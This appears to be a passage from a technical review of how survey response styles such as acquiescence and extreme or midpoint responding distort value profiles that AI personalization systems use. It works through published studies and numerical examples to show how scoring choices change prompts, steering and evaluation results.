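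The holiday study by Lee, Soutar and colleagues gives more support for asking people to choose. They asked travellers in the United States, Britain, South Korea and China about their values and what they wanted from a holiday, expecting, for example, that people open to change would want to step into the unknown. In the two Western countries, most of the expected links appeared with both ratings and choices. In South Korea and China, 10 of the 12 expected correlations were significant when people made choices about both values and holidays. Only 3 were significant when people rated one and made choices about the other, even after the researchers corrected the value ratings for each person's average.

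One explanation is that response styles hid the links in the Asian ratings. But best-worst values were no more closely linked to the holiday answers than rated values were, unless the holiday questions also used best-worst sets, so part of the agreement may come from using the same format twice. The same doubt applies to the personality studies that Bürkner and colleagues review. In three studies, forced-choice scores predicted the outcome slightly less well than ratings did, but two of those studies also used ratings to measure the outcome. Forced-choice scores predicted better than ratings in a study where the outcome was itself a forced-choice test. A fair comparison would need an outcome measured without ratings or questionnaire choices, such as people's actual behavior.

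Researchers also cite correlations between items as evidence for using choices instead of ratings. Soutar (2021), in *Using Best-Worst Scaling to measure all sorts of things*, describes managers who judged the importance of ten business strategies using both ratings and best-worst scaling. The average order was similar in the two formats (a correlation of .88). All 45 correlations between strategies were positive with ratings, from .14 to .75, but ranged from −.31 to .14 with best-worst scores. Soutar concludes that best-worst scaling overcame acquiescence. It probably did, but each manager's ten best-worst scores sum to zero, so they must correlate at about −.11 on average if they vary equally. The positive correlations would therefore have disappeared even if they had reflected the managers' real views.

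Soutar also sorted people in the United States and China into groups by their values. The groups based on ratings differed in how important they found everything, while best-worst scores produced four groups with distinct priorities, such as self-enhancement or openness to change. But *Schwartz Values Clusters and Tourists' Activities*, a study of tourists by Lee, Soutar and colleagues, found very similar sets of four groups with both formats.

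Choice-based scores can still be related to response styles. He and colleagues compared countries' response styles with scores from a forced-choice personality test made up of 104 groups of three statements. The test uses an IRT model, which needs a large number of traits, and it scores 32. In a second analysis, of 184,433 survey respondents in 26 countries, people gave more extreme ratings in countries whose test-takers scored higher on competitiveness and on reliance on data. This held after the researchers controlled for economic and social development and for individualism.

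He and colleagues take this as further evidence that response styles partly express personality. The scores came from job assessments, not representative samples, so differences between countries in who takes the test could also contribute. Either way, a correlation between someone's choice-based profile and their rating habits wouldn't prove that the habits had distorted the profile. The analysis also used country averages for the personality scores, so it can't show whether a competitive person favours the endpoints more than a modest person in the same country.

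## What personalization systems do with the scores

How much a response style affects an AI's advice depends on what the software does with the scores. If it uses only the order of a person's values, stretching the scores makes no difference. If it compares the scores with fixed cut-offs, stretching them can change the result, and someone who tends to choose the midpoint may get generic advice.

### From 57 answers to two values

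Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested both approaches on 132 invented dilemmas. In one, somebody has won a six-month residency to document street vendors, but three older neighbours and a sister with newborn twins rely on that person's help.

A language model first rates how relevant each of the 19 values is to the question, giving 1 for central, 0.5 for partly relevant and 0 for irrelevant. The software multiplies each rating by the user's centred score for that value and picks the two values with the highest products. If no value is relevant, the user gets an ordinary answer. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used only two values because steering toward more weakened the effect of each and made the text less coherent.

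The system can put the two values in the prompt or use them to choose which steering directions to add or which trained add-ons to switch on. The prompt presents them as things the user "STRONGLY values". It also lists as lower priorities up to two other relevant values that the user scores below their own average. For a user who cared most about achievement and self-direction, the model without personalization recommended staying home, but every version that used the value profile recommended the residency.

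For comparison, a full-profile prompt lists all 19 values with a priority label for each. The table shows the average rank correlation between the user's scores for the relevant values and how strongly the response expressed them, as rated by GPT-4o-mini. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match, and 0 means they are unrelated. The last column shows GPT-4o's rating of the reasoning, from 1 to 5.

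| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Logic (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | .13 | .10 | .06 | 4.00 |
| Demographics in the prompt | .13 | .08 | .07 | 3.95 |
| Full-profile prompt | .29 | .40 | .21 | 3.64 |
| Top-two prompt | .37 | .54 | .35 | 3.81 |
| Steering | .34 | .34 | – | 3.46 |
| Add-ons | .38 | .25 | – | 3.70 |
| Steering and top-two prompt | .48 | .54 | – | 3.16 |
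| Add-ons and top-two prompt | .52 | .59 | – | 3.41 |

On every model, naming two relevant values worked better than listing all 19, and knowing the user's age, gender, politics and ethnicity hardly helped. The strongest methods reduced the quality of reasoning somewhat, though 52 human raters penalized the add-ons with the top-two prompt less than the judge did (3.88, compared with 4.10 for no personalization).

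Human readers noticed the top-two prompt's effect, but it was small. In a second study, 51 people used a six-point scale to rate how strongly responses expressed certain values. The two target values averaged 4.62 with the prompt and 4.44 without it. Each person rated five responses of each kind, so a habit of giving high ratings would mostly cancel out.

The list of lower priorities seems to matter a lot. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh removed it from the top-two prompt, the correlation on a smaller set of responses fell from .36 to .30, about the same as for the full-profile prompt. The list depends on centring because the software identifies low priorities by their negative scores, and raw PVQ scores are never negative.

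### Priority labels

A stretch has its most obvious effect on the full-profile prompt, where the labels change at fixed scores: "strongly prioritize" above 1.0, "moderately prioritize" from 0.5 to 1.0, "near average" down to −0.5, "lower priority" down to −1.0, and "much lower priority" below that. The table applies these cut-offs to the five respondents, with the values in the usual order of benevolence, self-direction, security and power.

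| Respondent | Labels from centred scores | Labels from standardized scores |
|---|---|---|
| P and A | moderate, near average, near average, lower | strong, near average, near average, much lower |
| E | strong, moderate, lower, much lower | strong, near average, near average, much lower |
| M and W | near average for all four | strong, near average, near average, much lower |

With centred scores, P, E and M get three different descriptions although they have the same priorities. M's description contains no priorities. A description like that is roughly right for W, but M puts kindness well before influence. Standardizing the scores corrects M's labels but gives W the same strong labels.

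Poole and Jahanbakhsh describe the scores as centred and don't mention dividing by the spread. In an earlier study, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give the range of their PVQ scores as −5 to 5. This also suggests centring alone, because a standardized score among 19 values can't exceed √18, or about 4.2, while a centred one can reach 4.7. If the newer system uses the same scoring, as it probably does, the labels in the middle column apply.

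The cut-offs also make the labels sensitive to chance errors. If an error typically moves a score by half a point, P's benevolence gets the label "moderate" only about 38 percent of the time, "strong" about 34 percent, and "near average" or lower the rest. Giving the model the score with a margin of error would avoid these jumps between labels, but the score would still be stretched.

An uninformative profile does the most harm to users whose values differ from the model's defaults. Without personalization, the Qwen model's responses correlated at .17 with the profiles of users who put universal concern first and at −.04 with those of users who put dominance first. Suppose a midpoint responder has the reverse of M's priorities, with power first. A full-profile prompt made from centred scores would label all four values "near average", and the model would probably give its usual caring and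 cautious advice. A midpoint responder with M's priorities would get the same prompt but lose less, because the default suits them better.

### Multiplying scores by relevance

The top-two method doesn't use the labels. If all four values are fully relevant, it gives P, E, M, W and A the same two targets, benevolence and self-direction, with security and power as lower priorities. Extreme and midpoint responding multiply every product by the same positive number, so they can't change which two are highest.

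This works only because the scores are centred. Suppose benevolence is partly relevant to a question, with a weight of 0.5, and power is central, with a weight of 1. With raw scores, P would get 4.3 × 0.5 = 2.15 for benevolence and 2.7 for power, which puts power first. E would get 2.55 and 1.9, which puts benevolence first. Centring measures each score from the person's own average, and the weights then leave benevolence first for both P and E.

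The top-two method also ignores real differences in strength. W's score for self-direction is only 0.15 above W's average, but in the prompt it becomes something W "STRONGLY values". The steering method also ignores these differences, because it adds each chosen direction at a fixed strength. This benefits M but gives W advice that is too one-sided. If the strength were proportional to the score, W would get a suitably gentle push, but M would get one that is too weak.

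Random errors can still change the targets, especially for M. If every score has an independent error of about half a point, security outranks self-direction about 20 percent of the time for P, 34 percent for M and under 5 percent for E. The prompt does not indicate that the choice was close.

Negative scores cause a different problem. Multiplying a negative score by a relevance weight between 0 and 1 moves it up toward zero, so a value can rank higher because it is less relevant. Suppose a user's centred scores are −0.3 for security and −0.5 for tradition, with relevance weights of 1 and 0.5. The products are −0.3 and −0.25, so tradition ranks higher even though the user cares less about it and it is less relevant to the question. Raw scores of 3.2 and 3.0 would give 3.2 and 1.5, which correctly ranks security first.

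Irrelevant values have a product of 0, which is higher than any negative product. If P asks about a conflict between security and power, both products are negative, so the formula, taken literally, would select benevolence and self-direction even though neither is relevant. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's description of the prompt suggests that only relevant values are eligible. In that case, the prompt would present security and power as values P holds strongly, although both are below P's average.

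These errors can affect the choice of targets only when fewer than two of the relevant values are above the user's average. That may be uncommon, because most of the dilemmas probably involve more than two values. A simple fix would be for the software to use relevance only to decide which values are eligible, rank those by the user's score, and leave a slot empty when no eligible value has a positive score.

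Response styles can also affect the evaluation. Besides rank correlations, Poole and Jahanbakhsh report Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares how emphasis is distributed over the values in the profile and in the response. This measure requires converting scores into shares that add up to 1, and they don't state how they convert negative scores. One common way is to raise *e* to the power of each score and divide each result by the total. Benevolence would then have a target share of 47 percent for P, 66 percent for E and 36 percent for M, so the same response would get three different marks even though the three people have the same priorities.

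### Test profiles chosen for their spread

Poole and Jahanbakhsh had profiles from 959 Americans and tested the system on 152 of them. For each of the 19 values, they used eight profiles in which that value ranked first, and looked for eight that differed from each other as much as possible. They compared profiles on the 19 scores and the variance of those scores, giving the variance three times the weight of any single score. They wanted both peaked profiles, with a few values far above the rest, and flat ones.

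Response styles affect this selection because a stretch multiplies the variance by *s*². The variance of the four scores is 0.37 for P, 1.46 for E and 0.09 for both M and W. Someone with P's priorities is therefore more likely to be in the test set if they also have a strong extreme or midpoint habit. Including such people is a good way to find out where a system fails, but the averages then describe an unusual set of users.

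It may also have made the top-two prompt look better relative to the full-profile prompt. If the scores are only centred, a flat profile produces mostly "near average" labels, which give the model little information about the user. The top-two prompt presents two values as strong however flat the profile is. Poole and Jahanbakhsh break the results down by users' top value but not by the spread of their scores, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference comes from flat profiles. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) used other profiles in *EVALUESTEER* and found a similar advantage for relevant information, so flat profiles are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

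Taking eight people per value also gives rare priorities as much weight as common ones. When Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested each participant's highest-ranked values one at a time, dominance came up in only 4 of 564 trials and independence of thought in 84. Dominance is one of the values that models express least readily, so an average over typical users might be somewhat higher than the published average.

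### Ranking a social media feed

The earlier study by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used value profiles to reorder people's Twitter feeds rather than to write advice. A language model scored every post from 0 to 6 on each of the 19 values. Software then multiplied each score by the user's weight for that value, from −1 to 1, and added up the products. Posts with the highest totals went to the top.

In the first experiment, 141 people completed the 57-item PVQ. The software then ranked their feeds by one of their top four values at a time, giving that value a weight of 1 and all others 0. Participants saw this feed next to Twitter's own and correctly identified which had more of the value in 76 percent of trials. Only the order of a person's scores affects this ranking, so shifting or stretching the scores makes no difference unless it creates ties at the top of the scale.

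In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They recognized their feeds in about 73 percent of trials if they had changed one slider, and in about 62 percent if they had changed more than one. The sliders are also a rating scale, so response styles can affect these weights too. Doubling every weight doubles every post's total, so the order of the feed stays the same. The order changes if the same amount is added to every weight, because posts that express more values gain more.

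Suppose one user sets the sliders for benevolence, self-direction, security and power at 0.5, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.5, and another sets each of them half a point higher. One post scores 3 on benevolence and 0 on the rest, and another scores 2 on all four. Weighted by the sliders, the posts total 1.5 and 0 for the first user but 3 and 4 for the second, so their order reverses. Someone who pushes all the sliders up out of habit would get a feed full of posts that express many values at once. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that the reordered feeds expressed every value more strongly on average than Twitter's. People may well have wanted that, and the slider settings alone don't show whether habit contributed.

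Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared slider settings with PVQ scores for the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders. The correlation within each person averaged .39 and was positive for 94 percent of them. This kind of correlation doesn't change with a shift or stretch in either set of numbers, so the simple response styles can't explain why the agreement was so modest. Chance errors probably explain part of it. As Jahanbakhsh and colleagues point out, people may also want to read about things that aren't their guiding principles. If so, even perfectly corrected PVQ scores would be an imperfect guide to what someone wants from a feed.

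### Splitting answers at the midpoint

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) uses answers from 5,652 American and British respondents to the World Values Survey, without calculating scores for named values. It turns nearly every question into a choice between two statements, such as "religion is important in my life" and its opposite. It splits longer scales at the midpoint, so "very important" and "rather important" become the same answer.

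As with the five respondents' scores, this split removes a stretch, along with most real differences in strength, but not A's shift. It also makes M's answers less reliable than P's. With errors of half a point, an answer about self-direction would fall on the correct side of the middle about 73 percent of the time for P, 88 percent for E and 62 percent for M. Midpoint responding therefore still affects the data, but now it adds noise instead of shrinking the scores.

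A small neural network, the encoder, then converts the statements a person chose into 32 numbers. Xu and colleagues trained it to make these numbers help predict the person's answers to other survey questions. Nobody assigned the numbers a meaning, and nothing in the training separates values from answering habits. If a tendency to agree helps predict further answers, training favors keeping it in the numbers.

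One part of the training could strengthen this. To stop the encoder from treating everyone alike, Xu and colleagues created a mirror image of each user by reversing all their binary answers, then trained the encoder to give the pair opposite profiles. This makes sense for people with definite views, but the mirror image of someone who agrees with everything is someone who disagrees with everything, so the encoder learns to treat these two habits as opposite sets of values.

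Some evidence suggests that response habits don't dominate the result. On the World Values Survey, Xu and colleagues found that the system's steering varied most between people along a direction running from religious and traditional views to secular ones. In Borg and Bardi's PVQ data, by contrast, people differed most in how high they rated everything. A habit of agreeing could still affect the smaller differences in the 32 numbers.

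Another network turns the profile into a steering vector, which the software adds to the activations of Llama 3 8B at one layer. Users' vectors all have the same length and differ only in direction. The encoder also estimates how uncertain each profile is, but Xu and colleagues don't use that estimate to set the steering strength. The model is therefore steered as strongly for a user with vague or contradictory answers as for one with a clear profile, which they suggest changing in future work.

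The steered model predicted people's other answers 2.6 percentage points better than a model that had all their answers in its prompt. On questions that divided people more evenly, the two models did about equally well. With a different survey, Xu and colleagues also had models write opinions in free text. When the prompt contained the person's beliefs about the world, the models recited those beliefs in 78 percent of the texts, compared with under 1 percent for a version of the researchers' own method. That version agreed with the person's actual opinion only 1.2 percentage points more often than it did with an average profile.

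The system also chooses which questions to ask. It stopped after an average of 8.1 of the 131 available questions, by which point it had achieved about 94 percent of the improvement that a person's full set of answers would have given. The full set also consisted of two-way answers, so this comparison doesn't measure how much information Xu and colleagues lost by splitting the scales.

Eight two-way answers contain no information about extreme responding and very little about acquiescence. If a habit of agreeing decides a fifth of someone's answers, it decides one or two of the eight. Over 130 answers, the errors would largely cancel if agreeing moved the scores in different directions on different questions, but over eight they may not. A few pairs of opposite statements would help check for this habit. But the selection rule picks questions that predict other answers, and the second statement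 in a pair mostly repeats the first, so the rule gives no basis for including both.

### Putting the answers into sentences

Some researchers give the model survey answers in words instead of numerical scores. Ghate and colleagues rewrote respondents' World Values Survey answers as first-person sentences, about 200 per profile. They then tested whether models could pick which of two responses the person would prefer. When developers use such a model's choices to train other systems, it is called a reward model.

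The best model chose correctly in just under 75 percent of cases when given the full profile, which also included four preferences about writing style. With only the relevant sentences, accuracy was above 99 percent. Part of this gap arises because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 always chose correctly when given the relevant information. But models still had trouble finding the relevant sentences among 200, which is consistent with the top-two prompt's advantage.

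Rewriting answers as sentences doesn't correct for response styles. A respondent who agrees with everything is described as having many convictions, some of them contradictory. The model also loses evidence of a possible habit, because the sentences don't show that the respondent ticked the same box 80 times, as the original ratings would.

Ghate and colleagues used 18 respondents, one for each of 18 combinations of values, and chose the person with the most varied answers in each category. They mention both entropy and variance as measures of variety. Choosing by variance favours extreme responders. On a six-point scale, someone who answers only 1 and 6, equally often, has a variance of 6.25, while someone who answers only 3 and 4, equally often, has a variance of 0.25. Entropy measures how evenly a person uses the available answers, so choosing by it favours people who use the whole scale.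 It is 1 bit for both of those respondents and about 2.6 bits for someone who uses all six answers equally. A midpoint responder is unlikely to be chosen by either measure, so the benchmark probably contains few people like M.

In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) prompted models with a plain description of a person's values, a completed 40-item PVQ, or both. The description asked the model to imagine being a person who, for example, greatly values power, and explained what that means. Yehudai and colleagues measured how closely the links between values and behaviour in the model's answers matched those found in people. Across seven models, the average correlation was .59 with the description, .42 with the questionnaire and .56 with both.

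The averages combine models with very different results. For Qwen3 235B, the correlation fell from .56 with the description to .17 with the questionnaire, while for GPT-OSS 120B it barely changed, from .66 to .68. Some models can evidently work out a person's values from 40 ratings, while others need the ratings to be scored first.

This experiment can't show what effect human response styles have, because Yehudai and colleagues used questionnaires filled in by models told to hold one dominant value. A model given a real user's ratings would also have to detect that A's answers are all rather high or that M's are all close together. A capable model might do that if the prompt told it to compare each rating with the person's average, but it still couldn't distinguish M from W.

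### Steering by intensity

Most of these systems ignore how strongly a person holds a value, which limits the damage from extreme and midpoint responding. Some developers want to use that information, and *VALUEFLOW* (2026) presents a method for steering a model toward a chosen value at a chosen intensity. A developer who set the intensity in proportion to centred PVQ scores would steer the model toward benevolence twice as strongly for E as for P, and half as strongly for M as for P. An outside measure of the stretch, such as ratings of circles, would then be much more useful than it is for the top-two prompt.

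None of these papers compares a model's responses to raw and corrected scores. Researchers could do this with Poole and Jahanbakhsh's dilemmas by running the full-profile prompt on the same users with raw, centred and standardized scores, and counting how often the recommendation changes. If it rarely changed, the choice of correction would matter little for this kind of advice, however much it alters the profile.

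If the recommendation often changed, researchers would still have to find out which version suits the user better. For that, they would need evidence about M and W from a source other than the ratings used to build their profiles. Correlating each response with the profile behind it wouldn't show which is better, since a model can closely follow a distorted profile. If the model followed the prompt, the responses for M and W would each match their labels, "near average" for M and "strong" for W, whether or not those labels were accurate.

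## Testing a personalized AI against survey answers and real choices

The easiest way to check a value profile is to collect more survey answers from the same person. Researchers show a system some of the answers and measure how well it predicts the rest. But the person used the scale in the same way for both sets, so a system can improve its predictions by learning that response style, even if it learns nothing about the person's values.

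### Hidden answers from the same survey

Suppose researchers hide the answers about hedonism, to which P and A are both indifferent (*p* = 0). P's score is 3.5, and A's is 4.2 because A tends to agree. A system that uses raw scores can predict both, since A's other scores are also 0.7 points above P's. A system that centres the profiles removes the effect of A's tendency to agree, so it treats P and A alike, as an adviser should. But it does worse on the test because it predicts 3.5 for both and misses A's score by 0.7 points.

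A rough calculation shows how well a system can predict survey scores by learning only response habits. If shifts typically move people's scores by 0.5 points, priorities differ by 0.6 points between people, and chance errors are 0.5 points, the hidden scores have a variance of 0.25 + 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.86. A system that has learned everyone's shift but nothing about their values explains 0.25/0.86, or 29 percent, of this variance. A system that ignores shifts but captures half of the variation in priorities explains 0.18/0.86, or 21 percent. If shifts are 0.3 points, as in Weijters's Belgian data, the system that captures priorities explains 26 percent and the one that has learned shifts explains 13 percent.

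A pollster who wants to forecast survey answers should also learn people's response habits, such as acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements. For a system that gives advice, a test that rewards learning these habits partly measures the wrong thing. Xu and colleagues tested VISTA mainly on hidden answers to the same survey that its profiles came from. Because splitting the scales at the midpoint doesn't remove acquiescence, acquiescence may account for some of VISTA's accuracy.

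Researchers can avoid much of this by scoring the AI only on the order of two hidden answers from the same person, because shifting or stretching that person's answers doesn't change their order. Midpoint responders still look harder to serve because chance errors reverse the order of M's answers more often than E's.

### Scores based on distance

Another common test puts survey questions to a model and measures how close its answers are to a person's. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, calculate the score for one question as

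1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of possible answers

and average it over all the questions.

Extreme responders tend to do badly on this measure. The clearest case is a model that always answers in the middle, at 3.5 on a six-point scale. If the person has no shift, the distance between the two answers is |3.5 + *s* × *p* − 3.5|, or *s* × |*p*|, so

average score = 1 − *s* × (average of |*p*|) / 6

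The model scores lower for people whose answers are nearer the ends of the scale, even though its own answers express no opinion. A model that answers at random also scores lower for these people. On a continuous scale from 0 to 1, the random model's expected score is 0.75 − *d*² for a person whose answer is a distance *d* from the middle, which gives 0.75 for someone in the middle and 0.50 for someone at either end.

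The table gives the five respondents' scores with three models. The first always answers 3.5, the second has P's priorities and uses the scale plainly, and the third reverses those priorities.

| Respondent | Always 3.5 | Same priorities as P | Opposite priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| E | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| M and W | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| A | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

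E scores 0.91 with a model that shares E's priorities exactly. M scores 0.95 with a model that has no priorities, and 0.86 with one that puts power first and benevolence last. Differences between people on this measure can therefore reflect how they use the scale more than whether a model suits them.

Wightman and colleagues applied the measure to 50,116 participants in the 2023–24 European Social Survey, from 29 European countries and Israel. They put the survey's questions on values and opinions, including the 21-item PVQ, to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral. They asked each question 20 times and used the most frequent answer. The models' answers were generally closer to those of people with more education, more money and less religious belief. The average score was 0.09 higher in Sweden than in Bulgaria, the largest gap between countries, and about 0.01 higher for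 women than for men.

Wightman and colleagues checked for response styles by plotting each person's score against how far that person's answers were from the middle. They also calculated which demographic groups a model that always gives the middle answer would appear to favour. The groups differed on this baseline, but the pattern was unlike the one for the real models. They conclude that extreme answers don't explain their main findings but may contribute to some group differences. They compare the patterns in graphs and don't estimate how much of each gap the baseline accounts for.

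The formula gives a rough idea of how much extreme responding could affect the score. With P's priorities and a model that always answers 3.5, doubling the stretch from 1 to 2 lowers the score by 0.09, as much as the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria. Average stretch almost certainly doesn't differ that much between the two countries, so extreme responding is unlikely to account for the whole gap. But a 10 percent increase in stretch lowers the score by 0.009, about the size of the gap between women and men.

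Wightman and colleagues also reweighted respondents to give every country a similar mix of incomes, religions and other characteristics, and the gaps between countries hardly shrank. This is good evidence that demographic differences don't produce the gaps, but reweighting would not remove a response style shared by a whole country.

The effect is probably strongest for models that favour middle answers themselves. Wightman and colleagues say that Mistral Large and Claude Opus do this, but they give the Opus version as 4.7 in the main text and 4.6 in the appendix. Mistral Large and both Opus versions had the highest average scores of the ten models, between 0.70 and 0.75. They may share more of Europeans' values than the other models do, or answering cautiously may have raised their scores.

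Subtracting the baseline from each person's score would not correct for the habit. With the model that shares their priorities, P and E would each have 0.09 left, A about 0.01 and M zero, which would wrongly suggest that the model suits only P and E. The baseline also can't separate M from W, because people with mild opinions are close to the middle too.

### When a model supplies the missing answers

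Some systems let a model fill in answers that the user hasn't given. In *AI and My Values*, a model completed the whole PVQ based on a person's chats. The resulting profile also reflects how the model uses rating scales.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the age, education, job and similar details of 100 real Lithuanian employees, then asked the models to answer a 68-item workplace questionnaire as if they were those employees. In pilot runs, several models defaulted to 3 on the five-point scale, so the researchers told the models to use the full range. Even then, a simulated person's answers had a spread of 0.79 points, compared with 1.19 for a real person's. Neither a further instruction to avoid bias nor examples of real people's answers closed the gap between simulated and human data.

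If a model compressed answers about values to the same degree, it would resemble a respondent with a stretch of about two thirds (0.79/1.19).

A second audit by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), *Probable but Not Valid*, used the same questionnaire and 100 profiles to compare 47 models that write out their answers with 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each possible answer. When the researchers rounded the decision models' average answers to whole numbers, the simulated people's answers to a typical question varied only 24 to 59 percent as much as real people's. Picking answers at random according to the probabilities brought the distributions closer to the human ones but weakened the correlations between answers to different questions.

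Models can also tend to agree. GPT-6 Luna showed an agreement shift of 0.53 human standard deviations when it wrote its answers and 1.48 as a decision model. It was the only model in the audit available in both forms. The reason for the gap is unclear because the prompts also differed and the researchers couldn't verify that the two versions had the same weights.

All 14 decision models predicted individuals' answers worse than a method that used only the answer frequencies of 163 other employees, with errors 6 to 55 percent larger. A statistical model fitted to the same personal details reduced the errors by only 1 percent, so the details contained little information about how a person would answer.

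A user's earlier answers or conversations should be more informative than demographics. In a study that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė describe, Park and colleagues simulated 1,052 Americans and compared the simulations' accuracy with how consistently those people answered the same questions twice. Simulations based on interviews were nearly as accurate as people were consistent, and those based on demographics did worse. An interview contains few clues to how someone uses a rating scale, so learned rating habits are less likely to explain this success than to explain success at predicting ratings from other ratings.

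*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, by Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), measures models' habits when they answer as themselves. It uses a personality questionnaire in which roughly half the items are reverse-keyed. Only a shift moves answers to ordinary and reversed items in the same direction, so if *b* is the shift and *t* the trait, then across respondents

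Cov(ordinary average, reversed average) = Var(*b*) − Var(*t*)

The two averages should therefore correlate negatively if people differ mostly in the trait and positively if they differ mostly in the shift. The correlations for the five traits ranged from −.69 to −.82 among 20,993 people and from +.61 to +.81 among 56 models. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81 to 90 percent of the differences between models to the shift, compared with 9 to 16 percent of the differences between people. Five models gave the same number for every item.

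The shift was upward in some models and downward in others, and it was only slightly weaker in larger open models. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones but more biased than people. On the PVQ, such a shift would look like a set of values. If a company replaced the model that fills in missing answers, its users' profiles could therefore change even if the users themselves had not.

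Prompt wording matters as well. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) tested whether 12 models' answers to ten questions from values surveys reliably distinguish one model from another. For 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, the model's answers varied more across prompt wordings and repeated runs than the answers varied between models.

Mixing a person's answers with a model's can put the person's values in the wrong order. Suppose A hasn't answered the portraits for benevolence. The model correctly infers a priority of +0.8, but with a stretch of two thirds and no shift, it enters a score of 3.5 + 0.67 × 0.8, or about 4.0. A's own score for self-direction is 4.5, so self-direction wrongly ranks above benevolence. Centring the completed profile doesn't correct the order. The system could instead ask the model to place benevolence among the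 values A has already rated.

### Stated priorities and rated responses

A better test uses something people do outside the questionnaire, such as choosing between responses from an AI. PRISM, a public dataset that Kirk and colleagues collected in late 2023, comes close. Participants first used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how important it was that an AI be factual, creative, safe and so on. They then held a few conversations. At the start of each, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the participant rated every response from 1 to 100.

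Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 1,396 of these participants and their ratings of 29,347 responses from 21 models. Many of the participants' importance ratings for seven attributes were near the top of the scale, with helpfulness averaging 89.6 and factuality 88.7, so Chen and colleagues standardized the ratings within each person. They left 33 people out of the analyses of standardized ratings because those people rated all seven attributes the same, which left no spread to divide by. These 33 are only about 2 percent of the sample, but they may include some of the people with the strongest response styles.

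Chen and colleagues then tested whether people who gave an attribute more importance also more strongly favored responses that showed it. They measured each attribute with a simple property of the text: the number of numerals and capitalized words for factuality, the number of cautionary phrases for safety, and similarity to the prompt for helpfulness. They compared responses only within the same conversation, which removes the effect of any general habit of giving high or low ratings.

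The table shows how many extra rating points people gave a response that scored one standard deviation higher on a text measure when they had rated the attribute one unit more important. A unit is one within-person standard deviation for the standardized importance ratings and one between-person standard deviation for the raw ones. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Importance ratings | Average of seven attributes | Helpfulness | *p*-value for all seven together |
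|---|---|---|---|
| Standardized | 0.09 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.30) | .15 |
| Raw | 0.11 (0.06) | 0.50 (0.17) | .07 |
| Ranks | 0.08 (0.09) | 0.44 (0.28) | .24 |

On average, stated importance was almost unrelated to what people rewarded, and correcting for scale use made little difference. Only the raw result for helpfulness remained significant after Chen and colleagues corrected for testing seven attributes.

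Response style could help explain that exception, because people also rated the responses on a scale. They typically gave 3.7 more points to a response that was one standard deviation more similar to the prompt. If someone stretched their ratings by a factor of 1.3, the same preference would look like 4.8 points. That person would also tend to push the importance slider for helpfulness to the end, so the two measures would be linked even if everyone cared equally about helpfulness. Chen and colleagues repeated the main test after dividing each person's response ratings by their spread, and the average stayed near zero. But that check used standardized importance ratings, so it doesn't show what caused the raw result.

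The correction mattered more for response length, which the survey hadn't asked about. The seven raw importance ratings together predicted how much a person rewarded longer responses (*p* = .006), mainly because people who thought it more important for an AI to reflect their values rewarded length less. The standardized ratings did not predict it (*p* = .22). Stretch alone would produce the opposite pattern, since most people preferred longer responses and stretch exaggerates that preference. Standardizing may therefore have removed a real difference between people, but nobody had predicted this link, and it could be a coincidence.

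### Perceived qualities instead of text measures

The text measures were poor, so the weak overall result doesn't necessarily mean that the importance ratings are poor. For example, the count of numbers and capitalized words was almost unrelated to whether people found a response factual. People found longer responses more factual.

So Chen and colleagues replaced the text measures with other participants' opinions. For each model, they averaged how factual, creative or safe other people had found its responses. Now stated priorities did predict ratings. For each standard deviation by which others rated a model higher on an attribute, participants who considered that attribute one unit more important gave the model 0.93 more points on average. When the researchers paired each priority with the wrong attribute, the average fell to −0.06, so the result isn't just a preference for models that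 are good at everything.

This link is decent evidence that standardized ratings retain information about what people want. But Chen and colleagues report it only for standardized ratings, so it doesn't show that standardizing improved the ratings. Their advantage over the text measures may also be partly because averages over many people contain less noise than a measure of a single response.

When the researchers analysed the three kinds of measure together, they found no clear link for the attribute closest to a value profile, which is whether an AI reflects the user's own values (0.17, with a standard error of 0.29). This makes sense, because a model can reflect other people's values without reflecting the user's.

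Participants' written comments were a better guide to their preferences about length than the sliders were. Those who had asked for shorter responses in comments on other conversations favored longer responses less, and this also held when Chen and colleagues used only comments on earlier conversations. A comment such as "too long" doesn't involve a rating scale, so response styles can't produce it. But most people make few such requests, and the software that searched for them found only about a fifth of them.

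### Predicting what one person will prefer

The important test of a personalized system is whether knowing the person improves predictions of their choices. Chen and colleagues predicted which of two responses a participant would rate higher in conversations their statistical model hadn't seen. A statistical model that treated everyone alike was right 65.8 percent of the time. Adding the importance ratings lowered accuracy by 0.23 percentage points when combined with text measures and raised it by 0.02 points when combined with other people's opinions of the models. Written comments added 0.13 points, while a more flexible statistical model that still treated everyone alike added 1.11 points.

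Learning how much each feature affected each person's ratings reduced the squared error in the predicted ratings but didn't improve the predicted order. A response style could produce this pattern, since using more of the scale widens the gaps between a person's ratings without changing their order. Small improvements in the estimates of real preferences could also produce it.

People seem to differ in more than how widely they spread their ratings. Chen and colleagues divided each person's ratings by their spread and still found lasting differences in how much people rewarded length. But participants typically had only six conversations, far too few to measure an individual's preferences. When the researchers split each person's conversations in half and estimated preferences separately from each half, the two estimates correlated at about .02.

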